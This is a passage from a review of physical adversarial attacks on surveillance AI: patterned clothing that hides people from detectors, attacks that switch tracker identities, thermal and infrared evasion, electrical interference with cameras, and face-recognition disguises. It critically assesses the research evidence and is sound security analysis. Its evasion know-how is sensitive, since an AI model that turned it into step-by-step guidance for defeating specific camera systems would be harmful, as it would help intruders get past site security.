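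Covering part of a person's body also makes them harder to detect, whatever the pattern. In simulated tests by Wu and colleagues, a plain grey patch cut the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN from 82% to 50%, and a pattern designed against YOLOv2 cut it to 22%. Covering the person accounted for about half of the total drop. When the researchers printed their patterns as posters, this version of Faster R-CNN was the hardest detector to fool, and its performance fell only slightly.

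The TriPatch study tested its patches digitally on eight detectors, seven of them YOLO models. The eighth, Faster R-CNN, kept between 28% and 44% of its original precision on one set of pedestrian images, whichever detector the researchers had designed the patch against. The row and column labels for these results conflict with the researchers' description of them, and the figures here follow the description. The study did not include a blank patch for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the pattern and how much from covering the body.

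How a detector is trained can matter as much as its basic design. Wu and colleagues retrained several detectors from scratch in the ordinary way, and in simulation the patterns worked about as well on the retrained versions. Zhang and colleagues, however, tested their clothes on a version of Faster R-CNN whose training included deliberately altered images. The outfit that succeeded in 96% of frames against the standard version succeeded in only 5% against this one.

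That protection depended partly on what the attacker knew. Zhang and colleagues made another outfit, designed against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once, including the specially trained one. It succeeded in 65% of frames against that version and 96% against the standard one. Designing it required access to the specially trained detector, so the result does not show that an outsider could do the same.

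### What the trials leave unknown about commercial products

All these trials targeted research detectors that anyone can download, most of them YOLO models. This makes the experiments easier to repeat and compare, but leaves commercial detection software untested. Huang and colleagues used a commercial surveillance camera but analysed its footage with research detectors, not the maker's own software. Their result is evidence that a pattern can still fool a detector when filmed through a real surveillance lens and sensor, but not that Hikvision's detection software, or any other vendor's, would miss the wearer.

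A commercial detector could be easier or harder to fool. If the vendor has only retrained a public YOLO model on its own footage, the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that a pattern designed against the public model might still work. The pattern might do almost nothing if the vendor used another design or trained against altered images. Customers often can't tell which applies, because vendors seldom publish these details.

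The size of the detector also matters. Huang and colleagues say detectors that do more computation are generally more robust, and their main target was one of the smallest. They estimate that YOLOv5n needs about 8 billion calculations per image and Faster R-CNN about 180 billion. A small detector is a realistic choice for a camera that analyses its own video, but a system that sends video to a server can use a larger one. Most of these researchers also shrank each picture to 416 × 416 pixels before analysis, and a product that keeps more detail might give different results.

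### Weak areas when nobody wears a pattern

Detectors work better in some parts of a scene than in others, even when everyone wears ordinary clothes. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) filmed a person standing still for a minute in each of 72 arrangements. These combined three distances between 2.5 and 10 metres, three camera heights between 0.6 and 2.4 metres, and eight facing directions. They repeated the tests at different times of day.

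In the most extreme cases, changing only the distance moved Faster R-CNN's mean confidence between 0.56 and 1.0. Changing only the direction the person faced had almost the same effect, and confidence dropped most when the camera saw the person from the side. Light also affected confidence. Faster R-CNN's mean was at least 0.99 in every arrangement in the afternoon but fell as low as 0.55 at night. YOLOv3's scores varied more, and some were low even in the afternoon.

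The researchers then ran five detectors on public footage of three streets, including Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo. In each street, a detector's average confidence depended on where people were in the picture. The researchers estimated that, compared with walking directly or randomly, keeping to the areas of lower confidence would reduce a pedestrian's highest confidence score by 0.06 to 0.09 and their average score by 0.04 to 0.13, depending on the detector.

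These effects are small compared with those of the best clothing. If someone normally scores 0.9 and the detector's threshold is 0.5, a fall of 0.09 would not hide them, whereas AdvSerial lowered the mean score by about 0.45. The weak areas matter more for people whose scores are already close to the threshold, for instance because the light is poor.

In the clothing trials, filming people in ordinary clothes gives a fair comparison only if they stand in the same places, face the same way and are in the same light as in the footage of the adversarial clothing.

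As a countermeasure, Shams and colleagues propose a confidence threshold that varies across the picture. The system records the detector's usual confidence in each area and adjusts the threshold to match. With Faster R-CNN, this removed the pedestrian's 0.09 advantage in highest confidence and reduced the advantage in average confidence from 0.13 to 0.08. It also raised the share of people detected by three percentage points. It would probably cause more false alarms wherever the threshold is lower.

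## Tracking people over time

The best adversarial clothing hides its wearer from a detector in most frames but seldom in all of them. The tracker may still follow the wearer using the remaining frames, because it also has to cope with ordinary missed detections, such as when somebody walks behind a post.

### How a tracker follows a person

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common design. For each path, the tracker stores the person's position and velocity. When a new frame arrives, it predicts where that person should now be, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from imperfect measurements. If a person's box has been moving right by 4 pixels a frame, the tracker predicts a box 4 pixels further to the right.

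The tracker then compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new ones. It usually measures their overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The tracker chooses the pairing with the best overall match, assigning each box to only one path. Some trackers also compare what people look like. After each match, the tracker updates the path's position and velocity to values between the predicted and the detected ones.

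A detection that fits no path could be a new person or a false alarm, so the tracker starts a path only after several detections in a row. A path with no detection could belong to someone who is briefly hidden, so the tracker keeps predicting that person's position for a while before dropping the path. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds to start a path and 2 seconds to drop one. At the yard camera's 25 frames a second, that means 5 consecutive frames with a detection and 50 consecutive frames without one. Systems in use often have shorter limits.

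Suppose the man's box is 40 pixels wide and the tracker's estimate of his speed is wrong by 0.6 pixels a frame. After one missed frame, the predicted box is about a pixel off and still overlaps his real box almost completely. After 40 frames it is 24 pixels off, and the IoU is 0.25. *F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested two trackers, SORT, which rejects matches with an IoU below 0.3, and ByteTrack, which rejects those below 0.1. At 0.25, SORT would treat the man as a new person, while ByteTrack would continue his old path.

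Short gaps therefore do little harm. When Zhou, Ye and colleagues edited street footage so that the detector missed people for three frames, ByteTrack switched 3.45% of identities, and 0.35% in more crowded footage.

### What a 74.8% success rate means over time

The AdvSerial clothing hid its wearer in 74.8% of images. Suppose the tracker is already following the wearer when the detector starts to miss him at that rate. If each frame fails independently, the chance of *n* misses in a row is 0.748^*n*. If the pattern instead works either for a whole crossing or not at all, the chance stays near 75% for a run of any length.

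| Misses in a row | In one given stretch, if independent | Anywhere in a 250-frame crossing, if independent | If all frames fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 98% | 75% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 75% |
| 50 | 0.00005% | 0.003% | 75% |

If frames fail independently, the crossing will almost certainly include a gap of ten frames, which the tracker can bridge. A gap of 50 frames, long enough for the tracker to drop the path, would occur in about one crossing in 40,000. If the frames fail together, a 50-frame gap would occur in three crossings out of four. The per-frame failure rate is the same in both cases, so it alone does not measure the risk.

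If the man is already wearing the pattern when he enters the yard, the tracker first has to start a path. If failures are independent, a tracker that requires five detections in a row has only about a 17% chance of getting them at some point during the crossing, while one that requires two would almost certainly start a path. A stricter starting rule reduces false alarms but makes scattered misses more damaging.

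Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides an object must succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect a tracker that waits 60 frames before dropping a path. They get this figure from 59 successes in 60 frames. But if the attack's failures were independent, even that rate would hide the object throughout a given 60-frame stretch only 36% of the time. If the failures came in clusters, a much lower rate could be enough.

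Real failures probably cluster, because a person's posture, direction and lighting usually last for many frames. In the AdvSerial trial, the detector missed standing people in 91% of images and walking people in 64%. Even if frames were independent within each posture, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 40% for someone standing and 1% for someone walking.

Some designers also aim for long runs of missed detections. Huang and colleagues penalized each detection that interrupted such a run when they computed the AdvSerial pattern. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, computed patterns for shirts, trousers and hats over whole walking videos. They report that the printed clothes reliably lowered detection indoors and outdoors.

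### Measures for a whole path

Three measures show what a per-frame rate leaves out. The first is the number of identity switches. The second is the longest unbroken run of misses, in frames or seconds, which shows whether the gap was too long for the tracker to bridge. The third is the share of the path recovered, which is the share of frames in which the tracker had a detection of the person under the label it gave them most often.

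The table compares three hypothetical crossings of 250 frames. In crossing A, the detector alternates between finding the man for 10 frames and missing him for 15. In B, it finds him for the first 50 and last 50 frames but misses him in between. In C, it finds him in every frame, but the tracker changes his label halfway.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames missed | 60% | 60% | 0% |
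| Longest run of misses | 15 frames | 150 frames | 0 frames |
| Identity switches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of path recovered | 40% | 20% | 50% |

The man keeps one label from fence to fence only in crossing A, yet a per-frame test would rate A and B as equally bad and C as perfect. An acceptance test can report all three measures alongside the per-frame rate. Dela Cruz and colleagues list identity measures among the unresolved gaps in how researchers evaluate these attacks.

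Huang and colleagues are an exception. They tested the AdvSerial pattern in simulated video against three trackers that rely on a detector: DeepSORT, ByteTrack and QDTrack.

| Tracker | Longest run of misses, ordinary clothes | Longest run of misses, AdvSerial | Mean identity switches, ordinary clothes | Mean identity switches, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 frames | 74 frames | 1.0 | 1.8 |
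| ByteTrack | 8 frames | 47 frames | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| QDTrack | 13 frames | 13 frames | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a 50-frame limit, DeepSORT would have dropped the path and ByteTrack would have come close to dropping it. Huang and colleagues suggest that QDTrack held up better because it uses information from earlier frames to make up for missed detections. Its paths still broke about eight times instead of the usual three.

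More breaks do not necessarily mean a more effective attack. Against DeepSORT, the older AdvReal pattern broke the path about 22 times and AdvSerial about 5 times. But AdvReal's longest run of misses was 39 frames, compared with 74 for AdvSerial. These results come from simulation, so they do not show how long the runs would be with real clothes and a real camera.

### Attacks on a person's position or identity

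Instead of hiding a person, an attack can corrupt the tracker's record of where they are or who they are.

The main physical evidence comes from *PapMOT* by Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025). They printed patches on foam boards 50 centimetres square. Each patch lowered the detector's score for the person and produced a false box that overlapped the real one. The tracker could then match the person's path to the false box and give the real person a new label.

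Long and colleagues filmed three situations. In the first, one pedestrian carried a patch, and the tracker switched his identity within 30 frames. In the second, the carrier walked in front of another person, and the tracker switched identities and drew less accurate boxes for both. In the third, the patch stood still, and a pedestrian who was not carrying anything received a new label immediately after walking behind it.

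The patches were computed against the tracker FairMOT but also worked on ByteTrack, which is evidence that the attack transfers between trackers. Boards that were plain white, plain black or printed with an ordinary photo caused no identity switches, so covering part of the body does not alone explain the switches.

The patches worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, and generally only when they faced it within about 15 degrees. Long and colleagues do not report how many filmed trials they ran or how many failed, so their tests show that a printed patch can cause identity switches, but not how often it does.

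In their digital tests, Long and colleagues measured identity switches as a percentage of the maximum they considered possible, with half of the boxes under attack. On the MOT17 street videos, PapMOT scored 79.5% against ByteTrack, while the KU Leuven patch, designed only to fool a detector, scored 7.4%. Long and colleagues had used MOT17 footage to compute their patch, which probably helped. On the more crowded MOT20 videos, which they had not used, the scores were 53.9% and 6.8%.

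Jia and colleagues caused much more reliable failures by editing the video itself. They removed a vehicle's real box and added a false one slightly to the side, so the tracker recorded a sideways movement that had not happened. When the real box returned, it was too far from the predicted position for the tracker to match the two. In 20 driving clips, this took two or three altered frames on average. Altering three frames succeeded nearly every time, while just hiding the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time.

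The F&F attack is also digital. It replaces each real box with several false ones nearby, which then compete for the person's identity. With three altered frames, Zhou, Ye and colleagues switched 85% of identities on ByteTrack in the MOT17 videos, compared with 3.45% for hiding people in the same test. They say the attack may work less well on trackers that also compare appearance, because those trackers update their stored description of each person gradually.

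Tracklet-Switch, another digital attack, swaps the identities of two people whose boxes overlap. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*. On FairMOT and ByteTrack, they altered about four frames and broke 90% to 96% of the paths of people who overlapped someone else enough to be eligible. The error can last until the end of the video because each new match updates the path with the wrong person's position and, in FairMOT, appearance. About 80% of people in most of the test videos were eligible, but someone alone in view would not be.

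Lin and colleagues also found that short gaps can break paths. Just by hiding people from the detector, they broke 62% to 93% of paths, and successful attacks altered about six to eight frames on average. That share of broken paths is far higher than Zhou, Ye and colleagues found, probably because Lin and colleagues attacked only people who overlapped someone else. The tracker could match the hidden person's path to the neighbour's box. A short gap may therefore break a path in a crowded station even if it would be harmless in an empty yard.

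*BankTweak* reports that adjusting a tracker's settings for handling distance easily counters earlier attacks, and proposes an attack that alters the tracker's stored appearance descriptions instead. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, call that approach impractical because the attacker would need access to the software while it runs. An attacker who had hacked into the software would not need a printed pattern.

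Bouzidi and colleagues studied newer trackers that carry a learned memory of each person from frame to frame. The memory can compensate for a single bad frame, but it can also carry an error into later frames. They tested attacks on edited video and with simulated camera interference, but not on a physical camera. The attacks cut a combined score for detection and identity by up to about 30 points and increased identity switches more than tenfold.

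### Matching people across cameras

A tracker of this kind follows people within one camera's view. When the man leaves the yard and appears in a corridor, the system needs re-identification to connect the two paths. Rank-1 accuracy, one measure of how well this works, is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, tried to break this link with a clothing pattern that looks like ordinary decoration. They computed the pattern so that the software would rate images of the wearer from different cameras as less similar. Five people wore printed patterns in front of three cameras on a campus, at 14 positions roughly 5 to 10 metres away. Rank-1 accuracy was 27.1% with the patterns, compared with 87.9% for the same model on images of 30 people without them.

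The two figures come from different sets of images, so the difference between them does not measure the pattern's effect exactly. The paper gives the average fall at the 14 positions as 62.2 percentage points in the text but 74.3 in the results table. The individual results support the table's figure. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 80% depending on where the wearer stood.

In a separate test against another model, the researchers tried to make the software misidentify the wearer as a chosen person. That person was the top match in 47.1% of searches. Both tests were white-box, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could take photos from the surveillance cameras' positions beforehand. They left black-box attacks for future work.

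Surveys can make this evidence look broader than it is. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses the fall from 87.9% to 27.1% as its example of a clothing attack on re-identification. The 60% fall in matching precision that Wei and colleagues cite probably comes from the same experiment. A trial with five people and models from before 2020 is weak evidence of how current re-identification software would perform.

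## Infrared, thermal cameras and interference with the camera

Researchers designed the patterns described so far for colour images. After dark, many cameras film in infrared, where a pattern that relies on colour contrast may look quite different or disappear. Some sites also pair an ordinary camera with a thermal one, in the hope that an intruder who fools one will still show up on the other.

### What each kind of camera can see

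"Infrared" covers two different kinds of radiation. Near-infrared lies just beyond red and behaves much like visible light. It comes from the sun or a lamp and reflects off objects into the lens. Thermal infrared has wavelengths roughly ten times as long, and people, walls and trees emit it themselves.

The sensors in ordinary cameras register near-infrared as well as visible light. Many cameras have a filter that blocks near-infrared, which distorts colours. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that car makers often leave this filter out, partly because of its cost and partly because it makes the camera perform worse in poor light.

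Some night cameras light the scene with near-infrared lamps and record the reflection. Many of them use a filter to block infrared by day and move it aside at dusk. The night picture is black and white, and two dyes that look very different to a person may reflect near-infrared almost equally. The clothing trials in the earlier sections used colour images, so their success rates may not hold once a camera switches to night mode.

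A thermal camera needs no light at all. It records how much heat radiation reaches each pixel, which depends mainly on what each surface emits:

emitted power per unit area = *εσT*⁴

Here *T* is the surface's absolute temperature, *σ* is a physical constant, and *ε* is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily the surface gives off heat. Because the picture depends on both *ε* and *T*, a surface can look colder than it is.

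| Camera | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour camera | Colours, faces, number plates and printed patterns in adequate light | People in darkness |
| Night camera with infrared lamps | Shapes, faces and some printed detail in darkness, within reach of the lamps | Colours, or people beyond the lamps' reach |
| Thermal camera | People who are warmer or colder than the background, even in darkness or smoke | Colours, printed detail at an even temperature, or people behind ordinary window glass |

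In the yard example, a thermal camera would show the man as a bright figure on a cool evening, whatever was printed on his jacket. On a hot afternoon, when the ground is about as warm as he is, he might hardly stand out.

### How systems combine visible and thermal images

Designers can combine the two images at several points. Some systems merge the pixels into one picture before detection. Others feed both images into one neural network, which extracts features from each and combines them. The simplest arrangement runs a separate detector on each image and combines the results.

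Whether a pattern that affects only one image works therefore depends on how the system combines the results from the two cameras. Suppose the man's jacket lowers his score to 0.3 in the visible image but leaves it at 0.9 in the thermal one, and the threshold is 0.5. If the system accepts a detection from either camera, it finds him. If it requires both, it misses him. If it averages the scores, it gets 0.6 and finds him. On a warmer evening, however, the thermal score might be only 0.65. The average would then be 0.475, and the system would miss him, although the thermal camera alone would have found him.

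Networks that combine features from the visible and thermal images are harder to predict, because they learn during training how much to rely on each. If most of the training pictures were taken by day, the network may rely heavily on the visible image, and an adversarial pattern in that image could outweigh a clear thermal outline.

The two cameras sit side by side and record the scene from slightly different positions, so software also has to align their images by matching each point in one to the same point in the other. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on this alignment.

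### Physical results on thermal and combined systems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, tested patterns that hide people from thermal detectors. They filmed a person from 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres, from the front and from 45 degrees to either side, and used a confidence threshold of 0.3. Under these conditions the detector missed only 1.3% of people without a pattern. With the pattern, it missed the person in 94% of cases indoors, falling from 98% at 2 metres to 90% at 8 metres.

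The background made much more difference than the distance. Chen and colleagues also designed one pattern for the countryside and another for towns, and tested all three in each setting.

| Pattern | Success indoors | Success in the countryside | Success in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Designed for the countryside | 93% | 91% | 31% |
| Designed for towns | 94% | 69% | 80% |

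Chen and colleagues suggest that buildings and foliage activate different features in the detector, so a pattern that works against one background may not work against the other. Their panel that could switch between patterns was less effective than the fixed versions. With the pattern matched to the background, it succeeded in 82% of cases in the countryside and 56% in town. The abstract reports a rate of up to 91.55% for switching, well above any of the panel's results in the tables.

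The pattern's success also depended on the detector. In digital tests, it succeeded in 81% of cases against YOLOv5, 60% against Faster R-CNN, 50% against the transformer-based DETR and 24% against YOLOv8. A randomly generated pattern succeeded in 5% of cases against YOLOv5. Chen and colleagues filmed only one person at a time. They also did not design the pattern to fool visible-light cameras, so an ordinary camera beside the thermal one might still have detected the wearer.

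Long, Jiang and colleagues, who also designed the PapMOT tracking attack, tried to fool visible-light and thermal cameras at once in *CDUPatch* (2025). Sunlight warms some colours more than others, so a printed pattern also produces a heat pattern. They modelled this relationship and chose the colours so that both patterns would mislead a detector.

The tests used vehicles, not people. Drones carrying both kinds of camera filmed the patterns on printed boards placed on car roofs. Three patterns, designed against YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, worked from 10 or 20 metres up to 90 or 100 metres. They worked from the front, sides and rear, provided the vehicle was turned no more than about 50 degrees relative to the camera.

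Long and colleagues report success rates of 71.5% in the visible image and 75.6% in the infrared image, in what they describe as a real-world comparison. Plain boards in five colours succeeded in only 3% to 11% of cases, so covering part of the roof explains little of the effect. But the 71.5% and 75.6% figures also appear among the digital results for YOLOv5, the second at a different threshold. It is therefore uncertain whether they come from filmed vehicles, and the evidence that the patterns work outdoors is stronger than the evidence for how often they work there.

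The method should also depend on daylight. The paper gives this formula for the temperature of a printed surface:

*T*(surface) = (*αG*/(*εσ*) + *T*(air)⁴)^(1/4)

*G* is the strength of the sunlight and *α* is the share of it that a colour absorbs. Long and colleagues argue that the effect persists under cloud, when *G* is smaller but not zero. At night *G* is zero, so the term containing *α* disappears and every colour settles at air temperature. By this formula, the pattern would fade from the thermal image after dark, when many sites rely on thermal cameras most.

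The same group's later work uses clothing that doesn't need sunlight. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made T-shirts that look plain black until the wearer switches on a pattern, which appears in both visible and infrared images within 50 seconds. They filmed people in a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. In one example, the wearer's detection scores fell from about 0.85 to below 0.4 in both images after the pattern was switched on.

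This is a good control because the person and the garment stay the same and only the pattern changes. The detectors also still found passers-by in ordinary clothes. The shirts hid their wearers from both detectors at up to 30 metres and at angles within 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the visible-light detector began to find the wearer again, but the infrared one did not. Long and colleagues explain that the printed pattern had become too small and blurred. The heat pattern probably worked at longer distances because it is a large, simple shape.

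The abstract gives a physical success rate above 80%, but the paper presents the field results as pictures and does not break them down by detector, place or number of people. That rate is also surprisingly high compared with the digital results, which cover four detectors.

| Detector | Success in visible images | Success in infrared images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 50% | 89% |
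| Faster R-CNN | 47% | 83% |
| DETR | 38% | 80% |

Patterns usually become less effective once they are printed and filmed, but here the physical rate is well above all the digital rates for visible images. The researchers made shirts only from the ten patterns that had done best digitally, which may account for part of the difference. The images in the two columns come from different collections, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives no reason to assume that the thermal detector is harder to fool.

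Both of the group's studies appear to have used separate detectors for the visible and infrared images. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) addresses detectors that use both images, which the clothing evades, according to the title.

### Interference with the camera itself

An attacker can also interfere with the camera instead of changing the scene. Some methods shine unwanted light into the lens. Others add an electrical signal to the wiring after the sensor has converted the light. Electrical methods fall outside the usual definition of a physical adversarial attack, but they can cause the same missed detection.

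The crudest method is to dazzle the camera with a bright light, but this makes the whole picture unusable, so anybody watching would notice. Subtler methods use light that the sensor detects but people can't see. Zimmer and colleagues cast patterns of near-infrared light onto traffic signs. The signs looked normal to people, but cameras without an infrared filter recorded the patterns. Indoors, the software misread or missed the sign in every test at the standard camera position. Outdoors, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests, depending on the intended error.

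These results come from traffic signs and road-scene software, so they are little guide to how often the method would hide a person. They are more informative about cameras, because the attack worked on two different sensors and the researchers expect it to work on others, most of which respond to near-infrared in much the same way. A filter that blocks near-infrared removes the effect completely, but it also prevents the camera from using near-infrared at night. A surveillance camera that moves its filter aside at dusk would therefore be protected only by day.

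Strong ambient light also protects the camera. In one set of digital tests, the attack success rate fell from 96% in near-darkness to 20% at 5,000 lux, a level dimmer than most overcast days.

Most cameras record an image one row of pixels after another, so a light that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave some rows bright and others dark. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used the resulting stripes to make an image classifier give a wrong answer they had chosen in up to 84% of cases. They did not test a person detector.

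Light can also disrupt the network behind a camera. Video compression saves capacity by sending mainly what has changed since the previous frame, so rapid flicker, which changes the whole picture, increases traffic. Goldberg, Brodt and colleagues (2025), in *LED there be DoS*, aimed a flickering light at a networked camera and increased its traffic five- to sixfold, causing other equipment on the same network to lose data. An office camera that normally sends 2.5 megabits a second would then send up to 15. On a 100-megabit connection where other devices already use 85 to 90 megabits, that could take up nearly all the remaining capacity. The attack depends on cameras sharing connections with other equipment and having no cap on their traffic, and an owner can change both.

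Electrical interference works because cables and circuit tracks can act as aerials. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) explains that the outside signals they pick up add to the signal carrying the picture. The result is often stripes or false colours.

*PowerRadio* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested interference sent through shared electrical wiring on eight commercial surveillance cameras from five brands. The researchers recorded a person entering a room and ran the footage through YOLOv8 and a face detector. YOLOv8 missed the person in every frame from six of the cameras, and in 93% and 75.5% of frames from the other two. The face detector failed in 60% to 99% of frames. The hardest camera to affect had built-in noise reduction, but the faint stripes that remained still caused most detections to fail.

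These rates are as high as those of the best clothing, and they don't depend on what the intruder wears. But the researchers used a laboratory copy of a building's wiring, assumed that the attacker knew the camera model and could test a similar one beforehand, and concentrated on analogue cameras. Networked digital cameras might respond differently.

*CamPI* (2026) describes interference through the camera's power supply, which the researchers reproduced on six commercial cameras, including four from the surveillance brands Hikvision and Dahua. They also carried out physical experiments, but the main white-box tests were simulations. In those simulations, the best method changed the output of seven image classifiers in 91% to nearly 100% of cases. Classifiers only name what is in a picture, so these percentages don't measure how often a surveillance system would miss an intruder.

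*CamPI* suggests filtering the power supply, but that may not be enough, since Jiang and colleagues found that their interference bypassed such filters. They attribute this to poor shielding between wires and small electrical imbalances in the circuits, which the manufacturer is better placed to fix than the owner. Changing the software may also help. *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (Zhang, 2024) reports that training models on simulated interference recovered up to 91% of their performance.

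An operator who saw the footage would notice the stripes. *GhostShot*, a 2025 study, describes a more deceptive form of interference that put false images into the pictures from 15 commercial cameras and misled people as well as software. All 15 cameras used CCD sensors, an older type that most new surveillance cameras don't use.

### Is a second sensor a real safeguard?

A thermal camera is a safeguard against a pattern designed only for visible images. The best figures come from Long and colleagues, who removed the thermal model from *CDUPatch* so the software chose colours without predicting their heat pattern. Against YOLOv5, the attack's success rate fell from 73.8% to 20.7% in infrared images and from 69.2% to 41.3% in visible images.

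The table uses these rates to estimate how often a two-camera system would miss a vehicle. The estimate assumes that both cameras would find every vehicle without a pattern and that the two detectors fail independently.

| Pattern | Missed by the visible camera alone | Missed if either camera can raise the alarm | Missed if both cameras must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed without the thermal model | 41% | 9% | 53% |
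| Designed for both images | 69% | 51% | 92% |

Adding a thermal camera cuts the miss rate against the first pattern from 41% to 9%, but only if either camera can raise the alarm on its own. A system that requires both cameras to agree will give fewer false alarms, but it will miss at least as many vehicles as the visible camera alone. Owners who add a thermal camera to reduce false alarms may therefore make the system easier to evade.

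The second camera helps much less against a pattern designed for both images. In digital tests on vehicles, the two detectors had miss rates of 69.2% and 73.8%. They may not fail independently, since the same distance or angle can help or hurt the pattern in both images, but the rates add up to 143%, so both detectors must fail together in at least 43% of cases. The physical studies don't report the share of frames in which both detectors missed the same person, which an owner would need to know.

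Designing such a pattern takes more skill and equipment than printing one from the internet. Chen and colleagues work at a Chinese military university, and Long and colleagues at a Chinese military research institute. A thermal camera that can trigger the alarm independently is probably worth having at a site likely to face opportunistic intruders. The evidence for its value is much weaker at a site that expects a capable attacker, especially at distances under 30 metres.

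A thermal camera also protects a site only when it can detect people well by itself. If it detects people poorly on hot afternoons and the visible-light camera does so at night, the site has only one working detector at those times. Two cameras that share a power supply, cable route or network connection may fail together under interference, which none of these studies tested.

Many wireless cameras use a simple heat sensor to detect movement and start recording. The newsletter it4sec, in *Hacking wireless security cameras with a laser*, reports that researchers triggered false detections on 15 such cameras from up to 120 metres away. This could flood a guard with false alarms, though it doesn't hide an intruder directly.

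## Face recognition: disguises, masks and printed attacks

Face recognition systems identify people by comparing their faces with stored photographs, and they fail in different ways from person detectors. A surgical mask can prevent a face match but hardly affects person detection, whereas a patterned jacket may prevent detection with little effect on the face match.

### How software matches a face

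First, a face detector draws a box around the face. The software crops the picture to that box, turns the face upright and resizes the crop, to 112 × 112 pixels in several common research models. A neural network then converts the crop into a list of numbers, usually several hundred. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and different lists for different people.

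The software then compares the new list with a stored one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, give the usual measure, called cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, it is

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

and the software declares a match if *s* is greater than a threshold *δ*.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. An employee's stored face is (0.6, 0.8), and today's photo of her gives (0.8, 0.6). The similarity is 0.96, so with a threshold of 0.7 the door opens. If something on her face changes today's list to (1, 0), the similarity falls to 0.6 and the door stays shut. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let her in again but would also let in more strangers.

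### Gates, phones and watchlists

A phone or a passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing a person's face with the one stored for the identity they claim. A one-to-many search needs no claimed identity. The software compares a new picture, called the probe, with every face in a collection, called the gallery, which might be a police watchlist. According to 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design*, US police can now run such searches by pointing a phone at someone.

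A larger gallery gives the software more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. At a gate that makes a single comparison, an impostor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. Against a watchlist of 10,000 people, an innocent passer-by has about a 9.5% chance of matching somebody, if the comparisons are independent. To bring that back to 1 in 100,000, the owner would need a threshold so strict that strangers match only once in a billion comparisons. A stricter threshold also rejects more true matches, so a disguise doesn't have to change the face's list of numbers as much to avoid a match.

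The two uses also attract different attackers. Someone on a watchlist only needs to avoid being matched, which is called dodging or evasion. Evasion doesn't open a gate, so an attacker who wants to get in has to impersonate someone the system accepts. Impersonation is harder because the altered face has to resemble one particular stored face, not just differ from the attacker's own.

### Why a patterned jacket need not affect a face match

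Suppose the man in the yard wears a jacket that hides him from the person detector, then walks up to a door with a face recognition camera. The software crops the picture to his face, so few or none of the jacket's pixels reach the network that turns the face into a list of numbers. The jacket's pattern is also of little use against a network trained on faces, because the pattern exploits what a person detector has learned about bodies.

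The jacket could still matter if the system looks for faces only inside the boxes that a person detector has drawn. Systems differ on this, so a buyer would have to ask the vendor.

Distance often does more than his clothes to prevent the man from being identified. The yard camera described earlier records about 240 pixels per metre at 4 metres, so a face 16 centimetres wide spans 38 pixels. At 40 metres it spans 4 pixels, too few to identify anybody, although a detector might still find his body.

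### Printed and painted attacks in physical trials

In the best-known early study, from 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina printed computed patterns on eyeglass frames, which three people wore indoors in front of a camera. The frames almost always prevented the software from recognising their wearers. Impersonation was much less consistent and succeeded in about 16% to 100% of images, depending on the wearer and the target. One wearer passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. The main tests were white-box, meaning the researchers had full knowledge of the model, and used small sets of known people. They therefore showed that such attacks were possible, but not that they would work on a product.

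Yang and colleagues tested impersonation attacks on commercial face recognition systems. For 50 attacker-target pairs, they 3D-printed coloured pieces that covered part of the face. They computed the designs using open research models, without access to the internals of the commercial systems. On three online recognition services, the pieces raised the average similarity between attacker and target from 9–24% to 75–84%, depending on the service.

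They also tested two phones and two access control systems, all of which checked for false faces as well as matching identities. The attackers beat one device in 23 of 50 attempts and the other three in 6, 7 and 3 of 10. This is stronger evidence about products than any of the clothing trials, and it concerns the more difficult goal. But the main results don't compare the computed pattern with an ordinary printed copy of the target's features, so they don't show how much the computed pattern added. The devices are also at least three years old.

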